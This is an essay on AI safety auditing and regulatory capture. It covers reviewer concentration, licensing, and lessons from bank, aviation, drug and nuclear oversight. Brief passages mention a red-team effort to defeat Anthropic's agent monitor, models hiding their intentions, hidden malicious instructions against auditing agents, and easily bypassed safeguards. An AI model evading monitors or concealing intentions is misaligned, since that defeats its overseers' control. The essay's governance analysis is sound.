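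### How small the field is

In March 2024, METR had 20 employees and was the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. The field has grown since then, though METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. CNBC reports that Vals AI, which had eight employees, has almost quadrupled its staff this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. But Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability center at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the system of reviewers is "not robust enough right now".

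Most of the people and computers needed to review AI models are in the private sector. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs take private-sector jobs. Frontier developers' share is smaller, because these figures cover the whole private sector, including banks and startups. Still, the figures suggest that a university or nonprofit would struggle to build a large review team without hiring from industry or borrowing its computers. Hatheway adds that groups without a relationship with a developer often cannot get full access to its models and training data.

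A commentary in Fortune (2026) is more optimistic. It concedes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, but argues that specialist reviewers, cybersecurity firms and big audit firms already have much of what is needed. On this view, the lack of a system that requires and rewards reviewers' work is a bigger problem than a lack of talent. This is probably right for some tasks. Many security firms could test whether an AI agent can break out of a restricted computer. Far fewer people could judge whether a model's training has taught it to hide its intentions, and the developers employ most of them.

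### How early access makes a reviewer the expert

METR's history shows how a small group can become the recognised authority. Elizabeth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded what became METR, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests for AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic worked with it early on. The British government then made it a partner, and Barack Obama praised it publicly.

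In March 2026 Anthropic let one METR employee spend three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, and report that it revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer OpenAI also invited METR in, and in October Anthropic gave six METR employees better terms than it gave any other reviewer.

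Each of these decisions was reasonable. A company that must show somebody its secrets will prefer a group that has already kept such secrets. But an equally able newcomer may not get access because it has no such record, and it can't build one without access.

Experienced reviewers also help write the standards. People from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Fathom and AVERI helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends that the AI evaluation field set up a program to accredit frontier auditors. Existing reviewers could then help decide who else qualifies as a frontier auditor. As a check on this, Brundage and colleagues propose that the government give final approval to the standards of the separate "auditor of auditors". Many people at universities and elsewhere also co-wrote their paper, and they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

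People who write standards are an obvious choice when lawmakers want expert advice. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* describes an event on AI assurance at which seven congressional committees were represented. The panelists were Miles Brundage of AVERI, Conrad Stosz of Transluce and Gemma Galdon Clavell of the auditing firm Eticas, and Bri Treece of Fathom moderated. Brundage, Stosz and Treece all co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Fathom is one of AVERI's funders. Congressional staff could easily have missed these ties and assumed the three were independent of one another.

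The circle of experts may be small for innocent reasons. Hardly anyone was testing frontier models for dangerous abilities in 2022, so whoever started first was bound to become the expert. The science is also immature, which makes it hard to train many evaluators. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

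This explains why there are few specialists now, but it would not explain the same few groups still holding most of the privileged access in five years. A useful test is whether newcomers who do good work with public models later get to examine unreleased ones, and whether they keep that access after an unfavorable report. So far the evidence is mixed. OpenAI has given access to Transluce and Goodfire as well as METR and Apollo, but Anthropic still requires newer reviewers to get its permission before they publish.

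### What interviews and public comments show

Wei and colleagues provide some evidence about how influence works. In their 17 interviews, they showed experts a list of ways in which industry might influence AI policy and asked which ones mattered most. The most common answers were:

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
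| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status | 7 |

Agenda-setting includes promoting default standards and ways of measuring safety, and reviewers are most involved in this part of it. One interviewee noted that auditors attend and speak at the same events as people from the industry, and thought that "a bit of indirect influence is happening". Another compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because there are few credible experts who have no ties to the industry and would not later want a job in it.

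These counts show what the experts worried about, not how well each method works. Experts may be more likely to mention "agenda-setting" if they see it on a list than if they have to think of it themselves. The interviews were also about industry's influence on policy, whereas a closed circle of reviewers could form without any developer intending it. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a circle formed this way would not be capture, though it might still produce bad reviews.

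Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. If businesses were overwhelming agencies with technical material, we would expect their comments to be full of references. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow industry to capture regulators through information.

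A group of 38 of the 779 commenters, about 5%, made 54.8% of the citations in which an organisation cited itself. But this group was mixed, with 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Part of the concentration may come from a few organisations that comment often and at length.

The study covered public comments, which anyone can submit, and measured what people cited, not whether regulators were persuaded. People usually need an invitation to brief a committee or help draft a bill, so a small circle could have much more influence there.

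### Fathom and the FRONTIER Act

Fathom's work on the federal FRONTIER Act is a clearer example of a small group's influence. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that Fathom had helped draft the bill's language and provided technical expertise. Fathom was also the official sponsor of SB 813 in California, where a sponsor is an outside group that champions a bill and often helps write it (Fathom, 2026). Both bills are based on licensed verifiers, an idea Fathom has promoted.

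Some of the companies that would be reviewed also like the idea. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that he had met one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors to express support for its provision on verifiers.

There are good reasons to doubt that this is capture. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. When the bill was introduced, Fathom asked Congress to give the government more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. A group working for the developers would be unlikely to ask for that. Fathom was also not the only outsider to contribute. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Representative Peters, who supported the initial draft, credited input from researchers, experts and civil society advocates.

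OpenAI's support is also weak evidence. A company might support outside verifiers because it expects them to be lenient, because it wants scrutiny, or because it prefers them to a government agency that could refuse approval.

A more modest worry is that Congress hears mostly from people who already believe in private auditing. They may be right, but they are unlikely to tell lawmakers that the money would be better spent on government inspectors, or that nobody can yet audit well enough to deserve a licence.

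### What a licence did for the credit rating agencies

In 1975 the SEC changed its rules so that brokers could hold less capital against highly rated bonds, but only if the rating came from a "nationally recognized" agency. The SEC's staff gave this status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The staff published no formal criteria, and in practice looked largely at whether investors already relied on an agency's ratings.

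A newcomer therefore needed customers to get recognition, and recognition to get customers. Over the next 25 years the SEC recognised only four more agencies, and mergers absorbed all four, leaving only the original three by the end of 2000. Congress created a proper registration process in 2006, and ten agencies had registered within a few years, but the original three still accounted for well over 90% of outstanding ratings.

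The licence was only partly responsible for this concentration. Moody's and Standard & Poor's were already dominant in 1975, and investors find it convenient to compare bonds on a few familiar scales. But official recognition guaranteed demand for the leading agencies' ratings and made the agencies harder to challenge. Opening the market 31 years later did surprisingly little to reduce the concentration.

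Supporters of licensing in AI expect the opposite. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that verification is now done by a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and that licensing would turn them into a sector with more investment and talent. This could happen, because a law that requires reviews guarantees work for anyone who qualifies.

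If the Commerce Department required reviewers to have experience with unreleased frontier models, only groups that developers had already given access could get a licence, so developers would in effect choose the government's approved reviewers. The department could instead give every applicant a model with planted faults and license those who find enough of them. The FRONTIER Act would at least address this risk by having the Government Accountability Office examine reviewers' capacity and independence, and the barriers to entry, every year.

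A reviewer that nobody can replace is also hard to punish. After Andersen collapsed, four firms audited nearly all of the largest American companies. In 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of seeking a conviction that might have destroyed the firm, and many observers thought the fear of being left with only three firms was one reason. The same fear could weaken the FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke licences. If there were only two verifiers, revoking one licence could delay every developer's reviews, so the government would be reluctant to do it.

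### Do the costs of review shut out small companies?

Some evidence from financial auditing suggests that strict rules can drive out small firms. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, hundreds of small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that the firms that left tended to do lower-quality work than those that stayed, and that the clients they left behind seem to have got better audits afterwards. Although the rules made the market more concentrated, the public may well have gained.

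The evidence on the companies being audited is less encouraging. Peter Iliev, a finance researcher, compared small listed companies on either side of a size threshold for the act's rules on internal controls. He found that compliance raised their audit fees and, on balance, reduced their market value. This supports the market critics' claim that compliance costs weigh heavily on small firms, though it doesn't show that the rules shut them out.

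Most AI startups would be far below the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by amuse on X that is wary of the bill, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. Even if verification cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 1% of such a company's revenue. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that talk of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars.

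Only three of the 17 interviews covered how AI rules might affect competition. In one of them, the expert thought that AI companies were not yet trying to protect themselves through regulation because their products had yet to succeed commercially. That reasoning dates from early 2024 and is no longer sound. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that openly downloadable models are only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many views about AI safety are sincere, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. These companies now have more to gain from rules that hold those rivals back, whatever their reasons for supporting the rules.

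A shortage of reviewers could hold back new developers even if reviews were cheap. The amuse on X commentary compares the shortage to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. Suppose three licensed verifiers can each review four models a year, while five developers want to release three models each. Three of the 15 models would have to wait. Verifiers would probably give priority to developers they already knew, so a new competitor could be at the back of the queue. A revenue threshold would not help a company large enough to need a review but too new to have a regular reviewer.

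### When reviewers share the same blind spots

In a field with few developers and few reviewers, reviewers may also miss problems for reasons unrelated to money or ambition. They increasingly use AI models to do their work, as they did in the Hugging Face inquiry, and the best models come from the companies under review. If a developer's model has a blind spot, a reviewer who uses the same model or a similar one may have it too.

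Suppose a developer's own checks miss 10% of faults, and so do an outside reviewer's. If the two make mistakes independently, both miss only 1% of faults (10% of 10%). But they may tend to miss the same ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a standard formula for this. If each misses a share *p* of faults and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

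*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1% plus 4.5%, or 5.5%, so the reviewer would also miss more than half of the faults the developer missed.

Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than adding independent ones. If the opinions of any two reviewers have correlation *ρ*, then *n* reviewers provide the equivalent of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to slightly less than two.

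Experiments suggest that AI judges share errors, so a panel of them provides less independent evidence than its size implies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine models from seven families with human judgements on language tasks, and found that the panel was worth only two to two and a half independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors. Neither experiment tested safety reviews, where errors could be more or less correlated.

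Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate how much this might matter when an outside firm audits an AI agent that checks a company's purchases. In their model, a firm that uses the same family of AI models as the agent finds and reports about 9% of the faults the agent missed because of a hidden malicious instruction. A firm that uses a different vendor's model together with fixed, rule-based checks, and has better-protected records, finds and reports about 77%. These figures follow from assumptions the researchers chose, including that 90% of misses have a shared cause when the models come from the same family, so they indicate how large the effect could be but don't measure it.

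Reviewers could address this by using a different developer's models or repeating the most important checks by hand. In their study of public comments, Tran and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to classify sources, then checked 623 of its answers themselves and found three mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that reviewers who will not disclose which models they used should not get credit for independence.

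Human reviewers can also share blind spots. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Some problems are hard for everybody. Reviewers who trained at the same few companies, follow the same standard and read each other's papers might be even more alike. A common standard makes reports easier to compare, but it can also lead everyone to skip the same test.

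An overseer could measure this directly by planting 100 faults in a model and having two reviewers look for them separately. If each reviewer missed ten faults, but only one fault was missed by both, the second reviewer would add a great deal. If five or six were missed by both, the money would be better spent on a reviewer who works differently.

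## Are public and industry-funded overseers harder to capture?

Government inspectors do not depend on the companies they inspect for business, and they often have a legal right to see records those companies would rather keep private. These advantages would remove much of the pressure that private AI reviewers face, but some of the best-documented cases of deference to an industry involve public overseers who had both.

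### Bank examiners inside Goldman Sachs

Amodei compared embedded reviewers to bank supervisors, meaning people like the examiners the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) stations inside the largest Wall Street banks. By law, banks must give these examiners the information they ask for.

In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why the bank's supervisors had missed the coming financial crisis. Beim could question anyone, and everyone expected his report to stay secret. According to ProPublica, he found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that managers watered down findings until everybody could agree on them. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to delete the remark, but he refused. The commission investigating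 the crisis released the report in 2011.

Beim had advised the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, joined in October 2011 and went to work inside Goldman Sachs. Federal Reserve guidance called for banks to have a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and Segarra concluded that Goldman had none. The New York Fed fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

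ProPublica later set out the evidence on her finding. According to Segarra's official minutes, Goldman executives had acknowledged that they had no single policy on conflicts of interest. Morgan Stanley, the bank that examiners usually compared with Goldman, had a detailed one with 20 examples. Segarra presented her conclusion to specialist examiners from nine large banks, and another examiner present recalled that nobody disagreed. Her superior at Goldman, Michael Silva, replied that the code of conduct on Goldman's website was a policy. The code covered employees' personal holdings but not conflicts that arose from the firm's own deals.

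A committee that included senior officials from across the Federal Reserve overruled Segarra. Dudley, a former Goldman partner, told the Senate that the committee had "fully vetted" her finding, but Segarra never appeared before the committee, and the New York Fed would not say whether it had reviewed her evidence. She seems to have had the stronger argument about the policy. It is less clear why she lost her job. The New York Fed says it fired her for poor performance, and some colleagues found her abrasive. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

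The recordings also cover a January 2012 deal in which Goldman agreed, for a fee, to hold some shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which made Santander look better capitalized. Silva called the deal "legal but shady". But after a meeting with Goldman's executives, one examiner worried that pressing too hard might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. Goldman was required to answer the examiners' questions, but they had to know what to ask, so they still valued what it volunteered. An AI inspector with full legal powers would have the same reason to stay on good terms with a developer.

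Beim told Congress that this was a weak form of regulatory capture. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, was more careful. Its *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) acknowledges Carpenter and Moss's strict standard of proof, and therefore also examines wider "threats to independence" that the industry did nothing to cause. The distinction is useful here because the recordings show examiners deferring to Goldman, but little that Goldman did to make them defer.

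### What the bank supervisors changed

Dudley (2014), in *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, described the New York Fed's reforms. Examiners had to move to another bank after three to five years and spend more time at headquarters. Managers assessed them partly on their willingness to share their views. A committee from several parts of the Federal Reserve made the most important decisions, so that no person or regional bank could decide alone.

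The committee protects against one captured official, but every extra layer of review gives someone another chance to drop a finding. If correct but awkward findings have to get past four managers, and each manager approves 80% of those that reach them, only about 41% will get through.

Later reforms dealt with this more directly. GAO reports that examination teams must now give the committee a slide showing where they disagreed, and that the Federal Reserve launched a formal program for raising dissenting views in 2017. An AI reviewer could copy these measures with little effort. They make it much harder to deny that someone dissented, though they don't force anyone to accept the dissent.

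The problem has persisted. In 2017 GAO found that some examiners at the New York Fed still thought their freedom to speak depended on their team's leader. The Federal Reserve also did not systematically collect data on staff who moved to and from the industry, so it could not properly apply its own revolving-door rules. In 2024 GAO found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, did not require managers of its large-bank cases to rotate. Examiners of two banks it supervised worried that managers changed conclusions without consulting them.

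Regulators have also disagreed about whether examiners should work inside the banks they supervise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, planned to move hundreds of examiners out of JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and other banks. Joseph Otting, a former banker, cancelled the plan in his second week as head of the agency in 2017. American Banker reports that he called it impractical and thought rotating examiners already helped prevent capture. According to Financial Advisor, his predecessor, Keith Noreika, did not believe that working on site led to capture and worried about the cost of New York offices. The Federal Reserve still intended to relocate its staff.

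Having examiners on site does not guarantee that they will stop a disaster. Fortune's *Stung by criticism, Fed will review how it supervises large banks* (2014) reports that the Federal Reserve's inspector general found the Fed had missed opportunities to stop the "London whale" trades, which cost JPMorgan $6 billion.

The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* contains a more basic objection, that Beim mistook capture for a management problem. On this view, regulators with more power are more worth capturing, so the growth of financial regulation will make capture worse. This follows naturally from Stigler's theory but fits the Santander episode badly. The New York Fed's general counsel had restrained Silva because he did not want the Fed to assert powers it lacked, so more power might have led to tougher supervision in that case.

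### Boeing employees who certified for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei has proposed as a model for AI, does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes some of the manufacturers' own employees to approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint many of these people itself, but rules adopted in 2005 let approved manufacturers select and manage them. By the late 2010s, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that approved designs for the FAA, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

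Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had not told the Federal Aviation Administration about a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

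The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737.

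Besides the problems with delegation, the committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected, which looks more like ordinary capture. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries found in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. An inspector who has not been captured can also fail if the company lies. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

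Congress responded with a law in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and must review critical new design features before it delegates any decisions about them. Managers who interfere with these employees face penalties, and the FAA may not pay its own staff bonuses for meeting a manufacturer's schedule. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still influence their pay and furlough ranking.

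The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that ending the arrangement and having the agency do all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A government that regulated AI would face a similar choice between delegating the work and hiring enough people to do it. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would at least work for separate firms, so no developer's manager would set their pay. But the Commerce Department could easily end up like the FAA's Boeing office, with a few officials responsible for far more technical work than they could follow.

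### Drug companies' fees and drug safety

American drug companies help pay for the review of their own products. Until 1992 taxpayers funded the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and reviews of new drugs took about two years. Congress then let the agency charge companies fees, which now cover roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. In return, the FDA agreed to deadlines, and by the end of the 1990s a typical review took about a year.

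The FDA's user-fee program avoids the worst features of Gujarat's old audit system. A company cannot take its drug to a more lenient agency, and it owes the fee even if the FDA rejects the drug. The industry does have influence over the program, because the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies before Congress renews the program every five years. For the first ten years, the fees made reviews faster, but the FDA could not spend them on monitoring drugs already on the market to check how the faster reviews had turned out.

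The economists Ernst Berndt, Tomas Philipson and their colleagues found no significant increase in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons after approvals sped up. In a later study, Philipson's team estimated that earlier access to new drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most about 56,000 years of life were lost, even if the program was to blame for all the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn.

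In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote about capture with Moss, and two medical researchers found a problem that may not be visible in such totals. The FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs in the two months before a deadline, and those drugs were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a severe new warning. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's team corrected some errors but stood by the conclusion. Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, also found that drugs with faster reviews later had more reports of serious side effects.

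Both sides could be right, since a program can save lives overall while its deadlines let some bad drugs through. Carpenter's evidence is about deadlines, which Congress could also have imposed on a tax-funded agency. The industry wanted faster reviews, but patients with AIDS and cancer had campaigned for them too. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, it would be hard to show that the fees turned policy away from the public interest.

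The benefits of speed may not carry over to AI. A drug that arrives 12 months earlier can give a dying patient years of life, while few people would lose much if a chatbot arrived a month late. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The evidence on deadlines is more worrying for AI because Hassabis's proposed standards body would have at most 30 days to review each model.

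### FINRA's money and its blind spots

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator and Hassabis's model for that body, at least does not lack money. Its 2024 operating revenue was $1.62 billion, including $958.8 million in regulatory fees from member firms, according to Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a technology blog post hostile to Hassabis's plan. Most brokerages must belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes an investigation cannot take its fees to another regulator.

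FINRA's choice of targets is more troubling. Tech Trenches describes a study by Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. He found that FINRA had punished 18 investment bankers, none of them over advice on a public merger or a registered share offering, which make up a large part of investment bankers' work. Tuch called self-regulation of investment bankers a failure. Zero such cases in six years is suspiciously low, although his count can't show how much misconduct there was to find, and the SEC and private lawsuits also police these deals.

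It is fairer to compare industry-funded FINRA with the SEC than with a perfect regulator, and public funding did not make the SEC any quicker to act against Allen Stanford. Stanford, a Texas financier, sold investors about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit before the scheme collapsed in 2009. A committee appointed by FINRA's board found that FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 but had not investigated the core of the fraud. The SEC's inspector general then found that SEC examiners had suspected a fraud as early as 1997, and that the agency's enforcement staff had done little about it for eight years.

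It therefore seems that an industry-funded overseer can be large and active, but it may be more willing to punish small brokers than the most prestigious part of its industry. This would be a serious weakness in AI, where an overseer would have only a handful of companies to watch, all of them prestigious. Brokerages do not help write their examiners' questions, but Tech Trenches points out that Hassabis would have the new body develop its first tests in consultation with the developers and build independent ones only "eventually".

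### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They can go almost anywhere on site without notice, and they normally have to leave after seven years so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect. The plants' owners pay for nearly all of this through fees set by law, but cannot choose or remove the inspectors. An embedded AI reviewer could have the same daily access, secure funding and fixed term.

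The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a near miss in 2002. The year before, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) feared that reactors like its might have dangerous cracks, and asked their operators to inspect them by the end of 2001. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. After the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to reduce FirstEnergy's financial loss.

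Rotating the resident inspectors would not have changed that decision, because managers at headquarters made it. Senior officials who did not work alongside company staff every day also overruled Segarra at the Federal Reserve and the engineers at the FAA. Rotation is still worth having, and some of Beim's evidence concerns on-site examiners. But rules for AI oversight would miss much of the danger if they covered only the inspectors and not the officials who decide what to do with their findings.

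### The American AI testing center

The US government's AI evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has little of the power that bank or nuclear inspectors have, and it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. Hatheway reports that it works through voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, concentrates on national security risks, and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

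Its budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. That would pay for 40 people if each cost $250,000 a year, including computers and office space. FINRA collects almost 100 times as much in regulatory fees from brokers.

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares how nine industries arrange their audits and estimates that a public body might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could do simpler tests and audit company procedures under public supervision. The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure which arrangements work best, so it is better evidence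 of what governments usually do than of what they should do.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job in April 2026 after four days because of his ties to the company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned without public explanation in July, after three months. The head of the center's parent institute has run it on an acting basis since.

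Burns was probably removed because he had worked for Anthropic in particular, rather than on the principle that overseers should have no ties to the industry. The administration had earlier put two technology investors, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, in charge of its AI policy. In April it was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had in effect blacklisted in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

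In June the Commerce Department barred foreign users from Anthropic's two strongest models. It lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, saying the company had addressed its concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. So the government has strong powers over AI developers, but the center that tests the models doesn't hold them. Fall instead joined talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access, according to a Politico report summarized in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall*. It is hard for one person to both judge a company's models neutrally and negotiate their return to the market.

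The center then stopped publishing its safety reports, and by August members of Congress were asking why. It had published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but revealed little about its methods, NDTV reports. A center that criticizes only foreign models might be protecting American companies. It might also be pursuing a national rivalry, or publishing what it can, since anyone may download and test these Chinese models without the developer's permission. The administration finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but left it unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

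### Britain's AI Security Institute

The Associated Press reports that Britain's institute has about eight times the American center's budget, which would put the British budget at around $80 million. That money pays for more staff, but the government gave the institute no statutory power to inspect models when creating it in 2023. Like the American center, the institute depends on agreements with developers, and it cannot make a company wait for its tests. Anthropic gave it less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

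The institute has recruited heavily from the industry. Its senior scientists have included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This recruitment helps explain why developers take the institute's work seriously, but it carries the same risks as career ties between private reviewers and developers.

The institute publishes unflattering results, though sometimes without naming the companies involved. In May 2024 it reported that the safeguards on every model it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get around them, but it identified the models only by color. Researchers could learn from the report that safeguards in general were weak, but it was little help to a customer choosing between two models or a legislator deciding which company to question. A body with a legal right of access could have named the companies without fear of losing access to their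 models.

Another potential conflict is that the institute belongs to Britain's technology department, which is also supposed to attract AI investment and get public services to use AI. The department signed an agreement with Anthropic on AI in public services in February 2025, and one with OpenAI in July that covered possible investment in British data centers. Nobody has shown that either agreement affected a test. Still, ministers who hope a company will build data centers have a reason to want their own staff not to embarrass it.

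### Political and national security pressure

Governments have aims of their own that could bias their reviews of AI models. An administration might play down a danger in an American model to stay ahead of China, or exaggerate one in a model from a developer it is feuding with. Neither would be regulatory capture in the usual sense, because the industry would not have caused it, but the public would still get an unreliable review.

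Recent events in Washington have made this worry concrete. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They were to report to the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the center's findings could be altered or toned down to please the technology industry.

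Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, both of which it badly needs. Even before the change, it answered to a political appointee, the commerce secretary. But it was also part of a technical institute then, and outsiders could check its published reports. If staff answer informally to the White House and publish nothing, outsiders can't tell whether politics has changed a finding.

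Treating AI safety as a matter of national security also affects which dangers the government looks for. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that this approach encourages secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious crime and national security. These may well be the most important dangers, but even an independent agency will not find out whether a model treats job applicants unfairly if it studies only cyberattacks and biological weapons.

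Nguyen and colleagues want a new standards body to have rules from its first day on what it may classify, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit. They warn that the body could otherwise turn into a subsidiary of the intelligence agencies without those agencies' usual protections. Under their plan, a small group of intelligence officials with security clearances would help evaluators design tests but would not write them. The body would publish a rating for each model, give confidential details to the developer, and classify only its descriptions of dangerous abilities.

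Publishing the ratings would let outsiders compare them with the findings of private reviewers, whom the White House cannot fire. If METR called a model dangerous and the government rated it safe, Congress would at least know that the disagreement needed explaining. The comparison is useful only if the private reviewer also tests the model thoroughly, which still requires the developer's permission if the model is unreleased.
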